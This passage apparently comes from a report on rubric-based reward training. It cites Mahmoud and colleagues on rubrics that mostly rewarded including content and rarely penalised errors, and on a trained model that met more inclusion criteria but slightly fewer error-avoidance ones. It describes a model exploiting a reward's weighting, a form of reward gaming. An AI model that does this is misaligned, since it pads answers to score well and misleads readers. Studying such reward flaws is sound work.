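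The likely explanation, according to Mahmoud and colleagues, is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. The trained model met more of the first kind of criterion (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the second (49.6%, down from 51.6%). The researchers haven't tested this explanation by changing the rubric weights.

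Citation rewards penalise unsupported sentences, but most don't penalise supported sentences that the reader didn't need.
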